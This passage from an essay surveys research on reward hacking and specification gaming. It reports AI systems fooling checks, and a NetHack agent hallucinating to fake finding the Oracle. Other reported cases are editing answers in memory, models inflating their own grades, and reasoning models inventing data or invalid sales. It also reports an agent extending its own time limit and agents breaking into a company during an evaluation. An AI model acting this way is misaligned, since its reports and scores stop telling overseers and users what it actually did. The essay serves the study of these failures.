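In one traffic case, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which can score higher. Suppose 20 cars are traveling at 30 meters per second. If another car merges and slows everyone to 28, the average is 28. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 keep going at 30 and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

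Someone who tested only the small networks would have had little warning, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task in which a monitor gets one trusted policy and must recognize when another has gone wrong.

Four of the nine proxy rewards included the right considerations but gave one too little weight, and only one of these four went wrong. The other five measured something different from the true objective or measured it in only part of the simulation, and four of them went wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that designers should worry more about what a reward leaves out than about its exact weights.

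In the Riverraid case from the second group, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting. The larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points in the ordinary game, so the proxy was a good one. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

The count of five depends on how one measures ability. For example, the five include neither Riverraid reward, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on one of them, a proxy that underweighted smooth flying, the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell.

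The failure in the COVID simulation is also open to dispute. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political cost of restricting people before there were clear signs of infection, but a public health official might have considered it good policy.

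The experiment is still the best evidence for the prediction, because it was designed to compare weak and strong agents. It shows that greater ability can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one. But the researchers added the flaws themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real reward functions contain them.

### The Oracle on the first level

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to the 2018 collection of evolutionary anecdotes. Joel Lehman, who led that collection, and Victoria Krakovna, who made the best-known safety list, co-wrote it. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. The compilers mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten somebody, because they wanted behavior that surprised people working on something else. Like the earlier collections,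 it can't show how common such surprises are.

One example comes from the dungeon game NetHack. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent that could make progress in games where rewards are rare. They gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and prompted it for a preference. They then trained a smaller network to predict these preferences and used its predictions as an extra reward for the agent. The method resembles one that OpenAI and DeepMind used with human judges in 2017.

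One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Success earned 50 points, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts. (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent.)

When the researchers watched the NetHack agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent found another monster, stopped fighting, and tried to stay alive until that monster looked like the Oracle. The task's code checked only whether the Oracle appeared to be next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

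This behavior resembles that of the goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's analysis, which would program the delusion box to show it observations that count as reaching the goal. Unlike the bucket in the tomato garden, it arose naturally, as Amodei and colleagues had wanted, because hallucination was already part of the game.

The NetHack version is much cruder than Ring and Orseau's original, in which the agent could choose exactly what to observe. The NetHack agent had to wait for the right illusion and might die first. It also learned the trick by trial and error, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agent would work out such a plan in advance. It didn't matter whether the agent itself was fooled, because the code that awarded the points relied on the same false appearance.

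An agent trained only on the 50-point reward didn't discover the trick, presumably because it never played well enough to survive, kill the right monster and eat it. This fits the prediction, since the extra reward made the agent capable enough to find the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues called the result "misalignment by composition", because the two rewards led to acceptable behavior separately but not together.

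When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without much changing the meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. An equally sophisticated method could therefore produce either the exploit or the intended behavior. A one-line change to the task also ruled out the exploit by not counting success while the agent was hallucinating. The method still did well on this version, though it succeeded less often.

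Greater skill can also remove an exploit. In 2022 OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears even though the player hasn't made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from general imitation training kept collecting these items and never learned to make a pickaxe.

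Another agent, trained specifically on the opening minutes of human games, avoided this trap. It apparently already knew how to make real tools, which led to much larger rewards later. Going for the phantom items was a beginner's mistake, like leaving the room early in the example based on Irpan's story. Greater ability makes hacking worse only when the exploit yields more reward than the best honest play, as stopping on the ramp did.

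### Evolution with a language model

Some of the newest cases again come from evolutionary algorithms. Newer systems use a language model to write altered versions of a program, which produces much more sensible candidates to test than random changes do.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used this method to search for large sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, a problem in combinatorics. It contributed to the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the known bounds. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that the system also found many ways to cheat. Some programs altered their own inputs, and others returned complex numbers where the scoring code was designed for ordinary ones. In one case, the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

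That last trick has the same effect as deleting the answer files, as one GenProg program did, but GenProg found its solution by randomly changing a broken program, while finding and editing a location in memory takes several coordinated steps. Novikov thought that reward hacking was particularly likely when running code written by a language model, because the code can act on the environment that tests it.

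AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system of the same kind, had similar trouble. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe candidate programs that exploited the scoring function by returning an unexpected type of object that produced a high score. In Python, for example, a programmer can define an object that behaves like a list but returns any chosen length. AlphaEvolve's candidates can't modify the scoring function, a protection Lenat also gave part of Eurisko. But the function still takes their output as its input, so locking it prevents only some exploits.

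Bäuerle and colleagues also studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. An experiment could take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so discovering a loophole only at the end wasted a lot of time and computation. The designers added a short test run and a program that checks each new experiment for known kinds of reward hacking. The mathematicians otherwise worked much as Krčah had, by looking at the results and restating what they wanted. Bäuerle and colleagues treat this restating as a normal part of research rather than the correction of a mistake, because people often learn what their goal is by seeing what satisfies a bad description of it.

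In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up code for graphics chips using language models and evolutionary search. Some of the reported gains came from a flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct results.

In other systems the judge is also a language model, which gives the search something new to exploit. ACES, a system from 2024, used one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each one required, in order to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to its simple scripts that falsely listed many advanced skills as required. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill up with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeler.

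Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The fitness score was a classifier's estimate of how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found odd prompts that caused the classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned of this problem when it discussed adversarial examples and learned rewards. None of the early evolutionary cases used a learned model to score fitness, so in this case the safety researchers of 2016 did predict something new.

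### Models that grade themselves

The formal work on wireheading also led to experiments. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ordinary simulations make tampering impossible because they assume the reward always reaches the agent intact. In their simulated world, the reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push the blocks.

Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the true reward is 3, so the system puts the second block at position 3. If the agent pushes the second block to 9, it reads a reward of 9 until the system next updates the block. If it instead pushes the base block back to −6, the system still positions the second block relative to 0, so the agent reads every later reward as 6 points too high. Kumar and colleagues wanted a way to test agents for tampering before deployment, and left most of the experiments for later.

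Language models made the question practical, because developers increasingly use a model's assessment of its own work in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a short proof. It assumes that one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work produces at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, manipulating the reward at every step yields a total of 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by the best possible play yields at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is larger by at least 1 − r for any γ below 1. The proof assumes that the manipulation is always available and certain to work, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent had to be fairly confident that its box existed.

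They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer. In the second condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

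When Llama's own grades set its reward on the summarizing task, the reward soon reached about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and score were both about 0.20. On average, models that controlled their own reward overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, but overrated their judgments of film reviews by only 0.20. When the grade had no effect, models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55.

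The comparison between the two grading conditions is sound, because the models got the same instructions and only the source of the reward differed. The figure of 0.55 is harder to interpret, because the outside score for summaries was ROUGE, the measure that Salesforce's program had once maximized by writing fragments. ROUGE counts overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score low, and part of what Africa and Ting call overconfidence may be a fault in the measure.

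The result also fits Turner's account of simple learners better than it fits the theory of ideal agents. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high reward. A high grade immediately produced a high reward, so the models gave more high grades. This could happen without the models understanding the arrangement or wanting anything from it. The reward no longer depended on the answers, so training did not push the models to improve them. Mistral still kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades.

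Both models are small and about the same size, so the study doesn't test whether the problem grows with ability. Africa and Ting warned that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without the reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it, but they had no evidence of this.

### Reasoning models in eight settings

The most direct recent evidence on the 2016 prediction comes from *reasoning models*, language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner tested such models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something unintended.

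| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty file | Inventing an answer for the missing task |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales when it is short of its quota | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Send every customer a link for rating the service | Withholding the link from angry customers more often |
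| Programming | Pass a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing the wrong test too |

In the customer service setting, a model that withheld the link from 30 percent of angry customers and 5 percent of friendly ones would have a gaming rate of 25 percent. This measure is sensible because it doesn't count a model that only forgets the link.

Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models date from 2025 and now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. But the differences between them are evidence that the rate of gaming depends on a company's training choices and not on a model's ability alone.

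The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models to see what reinforcement learning contributes. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

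These pairs come close to a fair test, since the tasks stayed the same and the two models in each pair shared an origin. But the training also made the models better at complicated tasks, and some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the data entry setting to cheat. It may have rewarded similar exploits in coding exercises too, which would explain the large increase there. The researchers couldn't inspect the training of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't say how much of the gaming was a habit that training had reinforced.

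They also changed how long a model could reason, without changing its training. All six models gamed the tasks more often with a high reasoning setting than with a low one, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. However, every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. This is weak support for the prediction, considerably weaker than the training result.

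### Familiar exploits and unfamiliar ones

Many of the recent cases resemble those that Sims and Lenat encountered. When researchers rewarded agents in the game StarCraft II for damaging the enemy, the agents let the enemy's shields recover so that they could damage them again, just as the textbook's robot collected the same dirt twice. Dharna and colleagues report that in other experiments, StarCraft agents ran out of the area in which they controlled their own units, and the game's built-in program then fought the battle for them. Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and edited its code to extend the limit to four hours. Like Eurisko's rule H59, it could change something it should not have had access to.

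The possible harm has grown, though. Lehman argued in 2019 that the old exploits were harmless mainly because they took place in nearly empty simulations. In 2022 a DeepMind team used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Switzerland. The controller kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again, and the team took those coils away from the controller. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

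Designers can also tell a language model what they don't want, which they couldn't do with a genetic algorithm. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit in each setting and forbade it. Gaming fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming settings. In the data entry setting, permission to skip an impossible task also brought the rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Designers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of, so these instructions would probably help less outside an experiment.

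The models also write about what they are doing. In one run of the data entry task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that an article was missing, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Models trained with reinforcement learning more often wrote that they could get a high score without knowing the task. It isn't clear whether they noticed this more often or only mentioned it more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also doesn't measure whether a model that notices a loophole recognizes that the user would object to it. But a model that usually obeys an instruction not to invent a summary could presumably also say that the user doesn't want one invented.

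Sims's falling creatures had no information about what Sims wanted, so the obvious fix was to describe the goal better, but a language model often has that information already. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a machine could understand its programmers' intentions and still pursue the goal they had given it. The models that passed the faulty test after being told not to write special code for it are a small example of this, unless they misunderstood the instruction.
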